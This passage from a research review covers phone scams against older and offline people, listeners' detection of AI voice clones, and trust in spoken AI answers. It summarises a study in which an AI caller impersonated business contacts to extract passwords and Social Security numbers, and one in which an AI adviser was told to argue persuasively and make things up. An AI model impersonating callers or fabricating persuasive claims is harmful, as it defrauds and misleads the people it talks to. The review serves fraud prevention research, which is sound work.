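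A sample of this size could miss a small benefit, and many customers may never have noticed the message. One of the bank's fraud experts pointed to a more basic weakness in the message, which told customers not to trust callers who say they are from the bank. Customers who follow the bank's advice might just as readily follow instructions from someone posing as the bank.

Letters can reach people without the internet, and there is evidence that they help prevent fraud. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run with the US Postal Inspection Service, of 2,253 past victims of mail fraud. The researchers mailed some of them messages designed to help them resist and report scams, then tracked for four months whether participants responded to further mail scams. The mailings reduced repeat victimization by five percentage points (p = 0.029),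 or one fewer repeat victim for every 20 people who received them.

This is stronger evidence than a survey answer or a reply to a polite research assistant, because the participants were responding to real scams. However, it applies less well to phone calls. People who had answered a fraudulent letter evidently read their mail, and they could take as long as they liked to consider the next letter, whereas a caller can keep talking until the person gives in.

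Television reaches many people who are offline. The FTC's advisory group cites a 2011 survey in which 48% of older adults said they got information about avoiding fraud from television, twice the share who named websites. It adds newer surveys also show older people relying more on traditional sources. But the group found relatively little research that tested scam warnings directly, and called for studies that include people with limited internet access.

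A short warning by phone or mail, with reminders, is the best-supported approach for people who are offline. The right interval is uncertain, because two weeks was too long a gap in one experiment and three months was acceptable in another. An operator could have its phone-line assistant repeat a warning to regular callers at almost no cost, although none of these trials tested warnings from an AI voice. The FTC's advisory group recommends stating what is true rather than repeating the fraudster's claim, because older people in one experiment came to remember repeated false claims as true. A warning such as "We will never ring you to ask for a card number" would fit that advice.

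Callers who hear the same warning every week may stop noticing it, as people do with warnings on screens. An alert during a suspicious call would not require callers to remember earlier advice, but the group found that warnings at the moment of decision often fail too. Some people who paid fraudsters with gift cards had seen warnings posted in the shop but ignored them because the fraudster had told them to.

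### When people distrust genuine calls

Someone who hangs up on every caller would pass any of these mock scam tests. Scheibe and colleagues tested their participants only with a fraudulent pitch. Fewer acceptances after a warning could therefore mean that people recognized fraud better or that they trusted callers less. To find out which, researchers have to present genuine messages as well as false ones.

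Burke and colleagues measured interest in both fraudulent and genuine offers, and their results are mostly reassuring. The text lesson lowered people's interest in the fraudulent offers by 2.4 points and in the genuine one by 0.6. The video lowered interest by 2.2 and 0.3 points, respectively. At six months, participants who had received the reminder were still warier of the frauds but as willing to choose genuine investments as people who had received no lesson.

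In a Kenyan study of scam messages, only 2% of participants classified every message correctly, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization. *Scam Identification Ability* (2023) reports that people who read a short set of tips labeled more messages as scams but were no better at telling scams from official messages. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can You Spot a Scam?* points out that if people do the same in daily life, organizations may find it harder to reach their own customers. The study also found that less experienced users were more susceptible to scams. Such evidence about experience itself is unusual, although it comes from an online survey.

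In *Spot the Scam* (2026), training also didn't make younger or older adults better at telling scam emails from genuine ones. Participants judged a series of emails before and after either reading about the common features of scams or practicing on examples.

The difference may be due to the type of fraud. Burke and colleagues used investment offers with telltale features, such as exorbitant returns, that the lesson had just described. The Kenyan scams circulated alongside official messages and could be mistaken for them. A vishing call is more like the Kenyan case, since the caller tries to sound exactly like someone from a bank or a government office. General advice to be suspicious will probably make people trust genuine callers somewhat less.

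In *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, Boutilier, Warner and colleagues (2025) describe recruiting for a genuine project in Nova Scotia that assessed older people's needs and matched them with local services. One local coordinator thought that fear of scams was probably hurting recruitment. The team left voicemails that named the project and told people when to expect the next call. Some of the 27 participants interviewed later said that this made them feel safer, but it eased the fear only to a limited extent. All 27 had agreed to take part, so the evidence about people who were too wary to join comes only from the coordinators.

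Services that call older people to check on them face the same difficulty. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, two call attempts reached only 186 of 644 people, or 29%. A genuine service that called the same people without notice might also miss most of them. Boutilier and colleagues suggest offering people a local phone number, or a letter from an organization they already know, so that they can check who is calling. This should help, but criminals can send letters too. The invented agency in Yu and colleagues' experiment mailed its first letter five days before its agent began to call.

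## Experiments on AI-generated voices and AI callers

The mock scams described so far used human callers or recorded messages. An AI caller can hold a conversation in a copy of a particular person's voice. Researchers have tested whether listeners can tell a synthetic voice from a human one, or a voice clone from the person it copies, and whether they do what an AI caller asks. These questions are separate, because someone who can tell a clone from her grandson might still read out her bank details to an AI caller posing as her bank.

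### Synthetic or human

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024), 300 people listened to short clips online and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real recordings, and half were clones from ElevenLabs, a cheap commercial service. The listeners recognized 60.8% of the clones as AI and 67.4% of the real voices as real. About one listener in five did no better on the clones than the 50% expected from guessing.

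Such percentages are hard to interpret alone, because a listener who calls every voice fake will catch every clone. Researchers get around this with a measure called d′ ("d prime"). It compares how often people call AI voices AI with how often they wrongly say the same of human voices. If the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, and the answers give no information about which voices are real. The formula is:

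d′ = z(share of AI voices called AI) − z(share of human voices called AI)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The averages from Barrington and colleagues give a score of 0.27 + 0.45, or about 0.7. Someone who judged 84% of each kind of voice correctly would score about 2.

Listeners did even worse in an experiment reported in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people in Britain judged 40 human voices and clones of those voices. They called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human. The average d′ was 0.10, too low to distinguish from zero. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, so the listeners had fewer clues than everyday speech provides.

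Another 50 people were much better at telling real voices from generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone in particular. They called 41% of the generic voices human, compared with 81% of the real ones (d′ = 1.30). Generic voices are probably enough for most phone fraud, since someone posing as a bank employee doesn't need to sound like a specific person. Before the listeners knew that any of the voices were synthetic, they rated the generic ones slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 versus 53.8 out of 100).

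Unlike the clips above, those in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came from imitation fraud calls. The researchers used the opening seconds of eight calls in AI voices and eight in human ones. Their 22 American listeners identified 37.5% of the clips correctly, and their d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of voice apart, was near zero.

Bhatti and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as wrong, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that listeners did worse than guessing. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed the rest would average 37.5%. The d′ is therefore more informative than the percentage.

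With so few listeners and clips, the d′ is only suggestive too. Each person heard eight AI clips, so changing one answer can move that person's d′ by about 0.3. Only two men recorded the human clips, and if one of them sounded stilted, that would have lowered every listener's score. The most common answer was wrong for six of the eight AI clips, but if it were equally likely to be right or wrong for each clip, it would be wrong for six or more about 14% of the time.

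Many listeners explained that they took pauses and "um" as signs of a human speaker, although the AI clips contained them too. Some thought human speakers with a flat delivery sounded artificial.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments in an online listening game with clips from 138 voice systems. The players identified 71.2% of the synthetic clips, almost the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. But they identified only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which is very close to what Barrington and colleagues found with 2024 voices.

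The players recognized 64.1% of the genuine clips as real, down from 72.7% in 2021. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. However, some of the genuine recordings in the newer game came from collections that didn't exist in 2021, which may explain part of the drop.

Players also rated their own computer skills. Novices did about as well as everyone except self-described experts, who scored roughly four points higher. Lack of digital experience may therefore have little effect on how well people recognize a fake voice, but people who never go online could not have played the game.

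### Older listeners and telephone sound

Studies conflict on whether older people are easier to fool with AI-generated voices. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, though the listeners' average age was 35. Müller and Choong found no trend with age either, but they reported results only for players aged 18 to 49. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that older players were easier to fool in the earlier version of the game.

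Herrmann and Cui (2025), in *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function*, played sentences to 58 people aged 22 to 38 and 60 people aged 54 to 79. Part of the experiment used sound close to telephone quality. The older group more often mistook Google's synthetic voices for human ones, but both groups recognized human voices about equally well.

For roughly half the listeners, the researchers removed sound above about 4,000 hertz, slightly higher than the 3,400 hertz limit of a traditional phone line. This made no clear difference to how well listeners told the voices apart (d′), and the older group still did worse, so high-frequency hearing loss probably does not explain the age gap. In a second experiment with 161 people, those better at recognizing emotion from tone of voice were also better at spotting AI voices. Experience with assistants such as Alexa and Siri made no difference.

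These results may not fully apply to phone calls. The listeners wore headphones in a quiet setting, while a real line also cuts low frequencies and may add noise and distortion. Herrmann and Cui recruited online and excluded people who used hearing aids. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hard-of-hearing participants caught about 90% of the fakes that they could judge only by sound, as did participants without hearing loss. But such a high score suggests those fakes were much easier to spot than commercial clones.

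The quality of the voices may explain why the studies' findings on age differ. If a synthetic voice has slightly unnatural intonation, younger listeners can notice a flaw that older ones may miss. If a clone had almost no audible flaws, both groups would have to guess whether the voice was real.

### A clone or the person it copies

A fraudster posing as a relative needs a voice that the victim will accept as that relative's. In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people and, without mentioning AI, asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The typical listener said "same person" for 83% of the pairs that combined a real clip with a clone of that speaker, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for real clips of two different people with similar voices.

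All of these voices belonged to strangers, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. Familiarity did not help much in one of the twelve listening studies that Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*. Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor's voice, and people who knew the professor recognized the clone as fake in only 37% of cases.

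People may be a little more sensitive to voice cloning when they are close to the speaker. For *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. People rated a friend's cloned voice as no more trustworthy than a recording, and sometimes less. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher. But the researchers asked for impressions of each voice, and a slightly lower rating does not mean that someone would recognize a fake.

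A family emergency scam also gives the fraudster an excuse for any flaw in the cloned voice, because relatives expect someone who is crying, or calling from a police station on a bad line, to sound different. Gohsen and colleagues found that a light memory task did not generally make 30 listeners worse at spotting newsreaders' cloned voices, but such a task is much less distracting than hearing that a grandson is in jail.

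### What people told an AI caller

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested what people do during live calls. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company and gave them made-up public and confidential details. An AI system then phoned each person three times. In two of the calls, it made harmless requests. In the other, it posed as someone with a business reason for asking and tried to get one piece of protected information: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. Participants did not know that the callers were AI or that one of them was a fraud.

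The researchers tested four groups of 60 people in sequence and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) disclosed the information.

| Instructions before the calls | Disclosed | Refused | Put the caller off or redirected the request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be professional | 46 (77%) | 6 | 6 |
| Also, do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) | 5 | 16 |
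| Also, examples of what is confidential | 23 (38%) | 25 | 11 |
| Also, the company has been a victim of phone fraud | 20 (33%) | 25 | 15 |

The remaining participants gave false information or had technical problems.

After the general reminder, most people stalled, for example by suggesting a colleague or asking for an email. Outright refusals became common only when the warning gave examples of what to protect. Scheibe and colleagues' phone warnings likewise made people refuse more often only when they described the scam later tried on them.

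Participants gave away the executive's number in 49 of 80 calls, the Social Security number in 40 and the password in 35, so the type of information mattered less than one might expect.

After the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the participants said they had realized it immediately or within a few exchanges. Only 43 people had not, so if these memories are accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed something had recognized an AI. Some may have noticed only during a later call, and hindsight may have influenced their answers. Participants who recognized an AI may still not have suspected fraud, since many legitimate businesses use automated callers.

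Because the participants were role-playing, the experiment doesn't show how often people would disclose information in real calls. They had agreed to take calls for an invented company, where being helpful was part of the job, and they had nothing of their own to lose. Only about one in seven of the people who spoke to Yu and colleagues' agent gave digits from their own Social Security numbers. On the other hand, the AI caller was polite and didn't press people for long, whereas a criminal might threaten them with arrest. The participants were also warned shortly before the calls, and in other experiments the effects of warnings faded within weeks.

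The participants also differed greatly from people with little digital experience. Their average age was 37, the oldest was 68, and 95% rated themselves at least competent with technology. Figueiredo and colleagues found no significant link between age and disclosure, but their sample provides little evidence about people in their eighties.

The experiment had no human caller for comparison, so it can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a person. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) made that comparison with text messages. After a week of chatting, 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI partner and 18% with one from a human partner. The study had only 22 participants, so the difference is about six people, and a week of friendly messages is very different from a call from a supposed bank. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified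 which one.

Low cost is a clearer advantage for criminals. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that each fraudulent call cost about 39 cents. Participants complained about the system's slow replies and interruptions, and the average delay exceeded 2.1 seconds in a quarter of the calls. These flaws can help people recognize an AI caller, but newer systems may avoid them as voice technology gets better at listening and talking at the same time.

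### Calling back and family passwords

Older people already have ways of checking a caller that don't depend on the voice. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025) reports on six focus groups held in early 2025 with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. Many participants relied on younger relatives for advice. One followed a grandson's rule for unknown callers: "if it's that important, they'll leave a message." But some who ignored unknown callers had missed important information, such as urgent medical notifications.

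Many participants said they would contact a relative directly to check a suspicious story. Many had also agreed on a family password, or planned to ask something that only a relative would know. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she told him she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up.

The participants saw weaknesses in these methods too. A relative may not answer the phone, and people without close family have nobody to call. People will ask for a password only if something makes them suspicious.

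LaRubbio and colleagues recorded what people said they did or would do, which may differ from what they do when a caller frightens them. The evidence about behavior under pressure is indirect. In Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 240 participants put the caller off or redirected the request without being told to, which suggests that delaying comes naturally to some people. But a secretary can easily say that a colleague will have to help, and no one in the experiment faced threats like those older victims describe to the FTC.

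People sometimes call back on the number given in the fraudulent call, as 112 people did in Tu and colleagues' experiment. Someone who wants to check a story about a grandson needs to have the grandson's usual number in an address book or on a card by the phone.

A family password works on any phone, however good the voice clone is. The family has to choose it in advance, and the person who answers has to remember to ask for it and refuse excuses, such as a fraudster saying that he is hurt and can't think straight. A question about family life is less secure than a password if relatives have posted the answer online.

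A prepared response may help, as it did for people in AARP's work who planned how to end a sales call. But it is harder to hang up on someone who sounds like a grandson than on a salesman. Passwords also don't help when strangers pose as businesses or government agencies, as they do in most of the costly calls to older Americans. The FCC's advice to hang up and call back is more useful for those calls.

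### Listening for a fake

Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking, for instance with open-ended questions, because their listeners judged longer and less scripted clips more accurately. Figueiredo and colleagues found that longer calls were less likely to succeed, but their AI caller hung up once it had the information, so successful calls would tend to be shorter anyway. Keeping a real fraudster on the line also gives him more time to persuade the listener.

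Warnings and practice don't seem to make people much better at detecting AI-generated voices. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic. Some read beforehand that a malicious group was targeting the public, while others read that they were evaluating a promising technology. Which text they read had no overall effect on accuracy. Players in Müller and Choong's game got feedback after every clip, but their accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen. Part of that gain may come from weaker players giving up.

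Professional training doesn't solve the problem either. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for criminal cases. Both listened through headphones to speech in Czech, their working language. One recognized all 16 genuine sentences but detected only 4 of the 16 sentences from fully cloned ElevenLabs recordings. The other detected all 16 cloned sentences but also labeled 11 of the 16 genuine ones synthetic.

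False alarms like these matter because most callers are genuine. Suppose a woman answers 1,000 calls, 10 of which use a cloned voice. If she judges voices as well as Barrington and colleagues' listeners did, she would catch 6 clones and miss 4. She would also suspect about 323 of the 990 human callers, so fewer than 2% of her suspicions would be correct. She would soon have to ignore her suspicions or stop trusting her family and doctor on the phone. Automatic detectors can be more accurate than people, but too many false alarms would cause the same problem.

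Someone who could always recognize a synthetic voice still couldn't rely on that to identify a fraudulent call, because a fraudster may be human and a genuine phone-line assistant also has a synthetic voice.

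## Experiments on whether people believe and check spoken answers

A caller who reaches the genuine assistant still has to decide whether to believe its answer. The answer may be wrong because the assistant misheard the question, for example, or found a fraudulent phone number online. As with scam warnings and cloned voices, a fair test needs genuine cases as well as false ones. Researchers therefore measure discernment, or how much more credible a person finds accurate information than inaccurate information:

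discernment = average credibility of accurate answers − average credibility of inaccurate answers

At zero, the person finds wrong answers just as believable as right ones.

### The same answer, heard or read

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 1,222 people in Britain. They preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

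Participants were given answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. Some watched videos of a person asking Amazon's Alexa, which spoke the answers. Others watched ChatGPT type them out, or read them on what looked like a Wikipedia page. All three versions gave the same information. Half of the answers were accurate, and the researchers had planted two to four errors in each of the rest. Some errors were contradictions that people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised anyone who met a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf wouldn't notice them.

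In the first experiment, with 556 people, those who listened to Alexa showed worse discernment than those who read the Wikipedia page (p < 0.001) or watched ChatGPT type (p = 0.02). The second experiment, with 666 people, dropped two questions that had drawn odd ratings and removed the brand names for half of the participants. This time, both the listeners (p = 0.008) and the people who watched the chatbot (p = 0.03) did worse than those who read the static page, and the listeners did about as well as the chatbot group (p = 0.67). Removing the brand names made no difference.

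In both experiments, errors were therefore harder to notice in a spoken answer than on a static page. They were harder to notice than in a typed chatbot answer in only one experiment, so the evidence is mixed for someone choosing between phoning an assistant and typing to it.

The effects were also fairly small. With other influences set aside, an answer's accuracy accounted for 22% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The difference in discernment between the three formats accounted for 3% and 2%, respectively.

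Participants watched recordings and hadn't asked the questions. They were 42 or 43 years old on average, about 62% had studied or were studying at university, and all had signed up online. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in live conversation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A caller asking about her own heating bill may listen more carefully than a participant paid to hear about hookah smoking.

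### Why speech might be more convincing

Anderl and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that listeners, unlike readers, can't go back to a suspicious sentence. The other is that a conversational answer makes people feel that someone is present, so they apply the habits of human conversation, such as assuming that the other party is trying to be truthful.

At the end of each experiment, participants rated their overall experience. The table gives the average rating for the first experiment, then the second.

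| | Voice assistant | Typing chatbot | Static page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sense of an intelligent being (1–7) | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Ease of understanding (1–7) | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 86.9, 77.5 | 85.1, 75.2 | 85.9, 72.8 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which tests whether a difference in something like the sense of presence could statistically account for a difference in credibility. Both conversational formats gave people a stronger sense of presence than the static page did, and people who felt it more strongly found the answers more credible, which fits the explanation based on conversation. People found speech slightly harder to follow, and answers that were harder to follow seemed less credible, but listeners still found spoken answers more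 credible than the static page.

This analysis gives only limited support. The researchers measured the sense of presence but didn't vary it, so something else could have caused both the feeling and the belief. They also used the presence ratings to predict how credible the answers seemed overall, not how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

The explanation based on rereading has less direct support. The researchers did not record whether readers reread the text. They had predicted that readers would think harder, but participants reported similar mental effort in all three formats. In the second experiment, people who watched the chatbot type its answers could reread them but did no better than listeners.

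In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated AI system that answered either in text alone or in text and speech together. People who heard the answers as well as reading them found the system more humanlike and its information more accurate. When the system called itself "I" rather than "the system", its information seemed more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

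*Is hearing really believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2023), an earlier study of smart speakers that Anderl and colleagues built on, also found that people considered spoken information more credible than written information. Because a voice assistant tends to give one answer, while a search page usually lists several results, the listener may not learn that sources disagree.

### Who checks an answer

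In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, about 7% of participants (94 of 1,316) admitted looking up the information, and the researchers excluded them from the results. People who had listened to Alexa were no less likely to check than the others. This is mildly reassuring, though few participants had any reason to care whether the answers were right.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, and three of the six suggestions were wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for accuracy. They could check the suggestions by opening a web search with one click or using any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

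Checking was largely a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who said they trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources.

Visiting ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy either, although consulting another AI source did. The researchers chose questions with confusing search results, so a web search might help more with a simple fact such as a benefit deadline, but callers who are offline can't do one.

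The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which began its answers with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Warmth made no detectable difference to how often people checked. It did make them more likely to choose the chatbot's wrong answers. The statistical model gives a coefficient of 0.72, which converts to an odds ratio:

e^0.72 ≈ 2.05

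Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would therefore have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be from about 1.1 to 3.9.

Yazan and colleagues present this as an effect on overreliance. However, warmth also raised the odds of accepting correct answers by a factor of about 1.9, although this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may just make people more inclined to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, presumably because some who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

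Emojis have no equivalent on the phone, and this experiment didn't test tone of voice, which can convey warmth by itself. The participants were also unlike most inexperienced callers, since more than half used chatbots every day.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

Callers might learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with typed conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, and to make things up if necessary.

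For the first four conversations, some participants had an adviser that was always right and others had one that was always wrong. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants in the fifth conversation in the first three experiments, whose participants were students.

| Final question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
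| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answers became warier of the bad adviser. Without that feedback, participants followed it about as often as the good one. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). When asked afterwards, students who received no feedback in the second experiment rated the bad adviser as being wrong more often than the good one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they had followed its final advice anyway.

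Some participants in the third experiment saw only a message from the adviser naming the supposedly correct answer. Averaged across conditions, these messages changed 17% of answers, while conversations changed 42%. A phone-line assistant that gives only a short answer may therefore persuade callers less than one that argues for its answer.

These persuasion rates probably overstate how often people would believe accidental mistakes, because an ordinary assistant doesn't try to mislead anyone. The finding about feedback is more relevant to phone lines, because callers rarely find out soon whether an answer was correct. The man in the earlier example who missed the heating-bill deadline learns of the mistake weeks later, and by then he may have acted on several other answers.

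In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled which answers were wrong, so the results show how well people catch errors, not how often current models make them. A better AI model would give callers fewer wrong answers, but the remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to notice.

Knowing that the adviser was an AI didn't protect people either. In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked to either an AI or a human adviser without being told which. Across all conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time, even though 94% of those who talked to the AI recognized it as one. In Figueiredo and colleagues' mock calls, many people who recognized the AI also gave it confidential information.

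### Whether older or inexperienced people trust AI more

Surveys give little support to the idea that older people, or people new to AI, will trust a talking assistant more. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,000 Americans. On a trust scale from 6 to 30, people who had used a language model averaged 14.55, while those who had never used one averaged 7.42. Among users, younger people and men reported more reliance.

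The questions partly explain the gap between users and non-users. One item is about spending a lot of time improving prompts, and another is about feeling dismay at being without a language model. Someone who has never used one can hardly agree with either, so a score near the minimum doesn't show that a first-time caller will doubt what she hears.

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and asked more directly whether they trusted AI-generated information on six topics. On health, 67% trusted it at least somewhat. Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, and weekly users had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting the information, depending on the topic.

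Age had a smaller effect, in the direction people often assume. Each extra decade of age raised the odds of trust by 12% to 14% for elections, legal matters and health, but had no detectable effect for the other topics. Over 50 years, this compounds to roughly 1.8 or 1.9 times the odds. These figures compare people who use chatbots equally often, but older people tend to use them less. Almost 93% of the sample had tried a language model and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, so the survey provides little evidence about people who are offline. Only 1% of regular users relied mainly on spoken replies.

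*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports a rare experiment with older people who had mostly never used a language model. The researchers, working in Japan, tested 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Only 9 of the older participants had used a language model, compared with 47 of the younger ones. The two groups trusted AI about equally, with average scores of 23.1 and 23.5 out of 35.

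Participants judged two moral dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. In one, they could divert a runaway trolley by pulling a switch. In the other, they would have to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. They then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their judgment, read the argument aloud and judged again.

In the switch dilemma, 39% of older people reversed their judgments, compared with 23% of younger people. In the footbridge dilemma, 41% of older people and 32% of younger people did. The overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). However, older people shifted their ratings significantly further in the switch dilemma, though not always enough to change sides.

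Neither trust in AI nor previous use of a language model predicted who reversed. The test of previous use was weak, though, because only nine older people had any experience and only nine younger people had none, so the researchers could barely separate inexperience from age. People were more likely to change their minds when they had found the judgment difficult and, for the switch, when they had felt less confident in it.

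The moral dilemmas also had no correct answers, so changing sides wasn't necessarily a mistake. Tamura and colleagues didn't include a human arguing the same case, who might have moved older people just as much. But the experiment still shows why an operator shouldn't use a survey about trust to decide which callers need protection. Similarly, the British participants in Anderl and colleagues' experiments found particular answers more credible when Alexa spoke them, but when asked afterwards about sources in general, they rated encyclopedias the most trustworthy.

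Inexperience may matter more for catching errors than for trust. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who knew more about AI and chatbots were better at finding the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Older participants tended to know slightly less about the technology. These are correlations among people comfortable enough online to install a browser extension, and no comparable result exists for people whose only experience of AI is by phone. Still, a first-time caller could be wary of AI in general without knowing what kinds of mistakes to listen for.

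### Emotional reliance

Some people turn to an assistant for comfort or company, and may come to depend on it. In Enock and Margetts' survey, 31% of weekly users sought personal or emotional support from a language model at least occasionally, though older users were less likely to do so. A voice seems more personal than text, but that alone doesn't show that a spoken assistant carries a greater risk of dependence.

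In a randomized trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants disclosed more about themselves by text than by voice. Voice appeared at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but these advantages shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

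Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and greater dependence. The researchers didn't control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The trial doesn't support the claim that voice is always riskier. It also doesn't show that a phone-line assistant is safe for a lonely person, since the participants used an app for a month and a widow who lives alone might have few other conversations.

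The amount of contact may matter more than the voice. A caller limited to the free monthly minutes on 1-800-ChatGPT averages about a minute a day at most, so they can hardly become a heavy user. A service that calls an older person every day to chat could take up far more of their time.

### Changing how the assistant speaks

None of these experiments used a telephone line, so they can't show how well the ways of speaking they suggest would work for callers. One option is to make the assistant sound less warm. Anderl and colleagues suggest making information searches feel less like talking to a person, and the results from Yazan and colleagues give some reason to drop compliments such as "Amazing question!"

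However, older people may not welcome a colder assistant. In *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026), 140 older adults watched illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant spoke to an older man at home. They rated the assistant more favorably when it was agreeable, but the ratings didn't measure whether they would have noticed a mistake. An operator could remove the flattery and keep ordinary politeness, but Yazan and colleagues tested praise, emojis and friendly offers together, so their results don't show which of these had the effect.

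Mathur and colleagues also varied the evidence Robin cited for its reminders and emergency alerts. Some explanations referred to earlier conversations and others to live data from home sensors. Participants responded especially well to the sensor explanations in emergencies. A phone-line assistant usually has no such sensors, but it can name the office its information came from and give the date. If the assistant said that a deadline for help with heating bills came from last year's guidance, the caller might notice that it may be out of date.

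Naming a source could also make a wrong answer more persuasive, especially if the caller can't look it up. Mathur and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which explanations given in conversation improved people's understanding but led to overreliance. An operator would need to test right and wrong answers, with and without a spoken source, before assuming that naming sources helps.

Expressing doubt has better support, though only in text. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The word "I" may therefore be useful when an assistant admits uncertainty, even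 though Cohn and colleagues' results could be read as a reason to avoid it altogether.

Warnings that an answer may be wrong have to be selective. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a warning before each one leads one caller in ten to disregard the answer. Then 5 callers would disregard a wrong answer, and 95 would disregard a right one. If the assistant warned only about its 100 least reliable answers, and 40 of those were wrong, 4 callers would disregard a wrong answer and only 6 a right one. This depends on the assistant recognizing which of its answers are unreliable. Anderl and colleagues mention promising research on highlighting doubtful parts of a written reply. A phone line would need to mark them in words or by tone.

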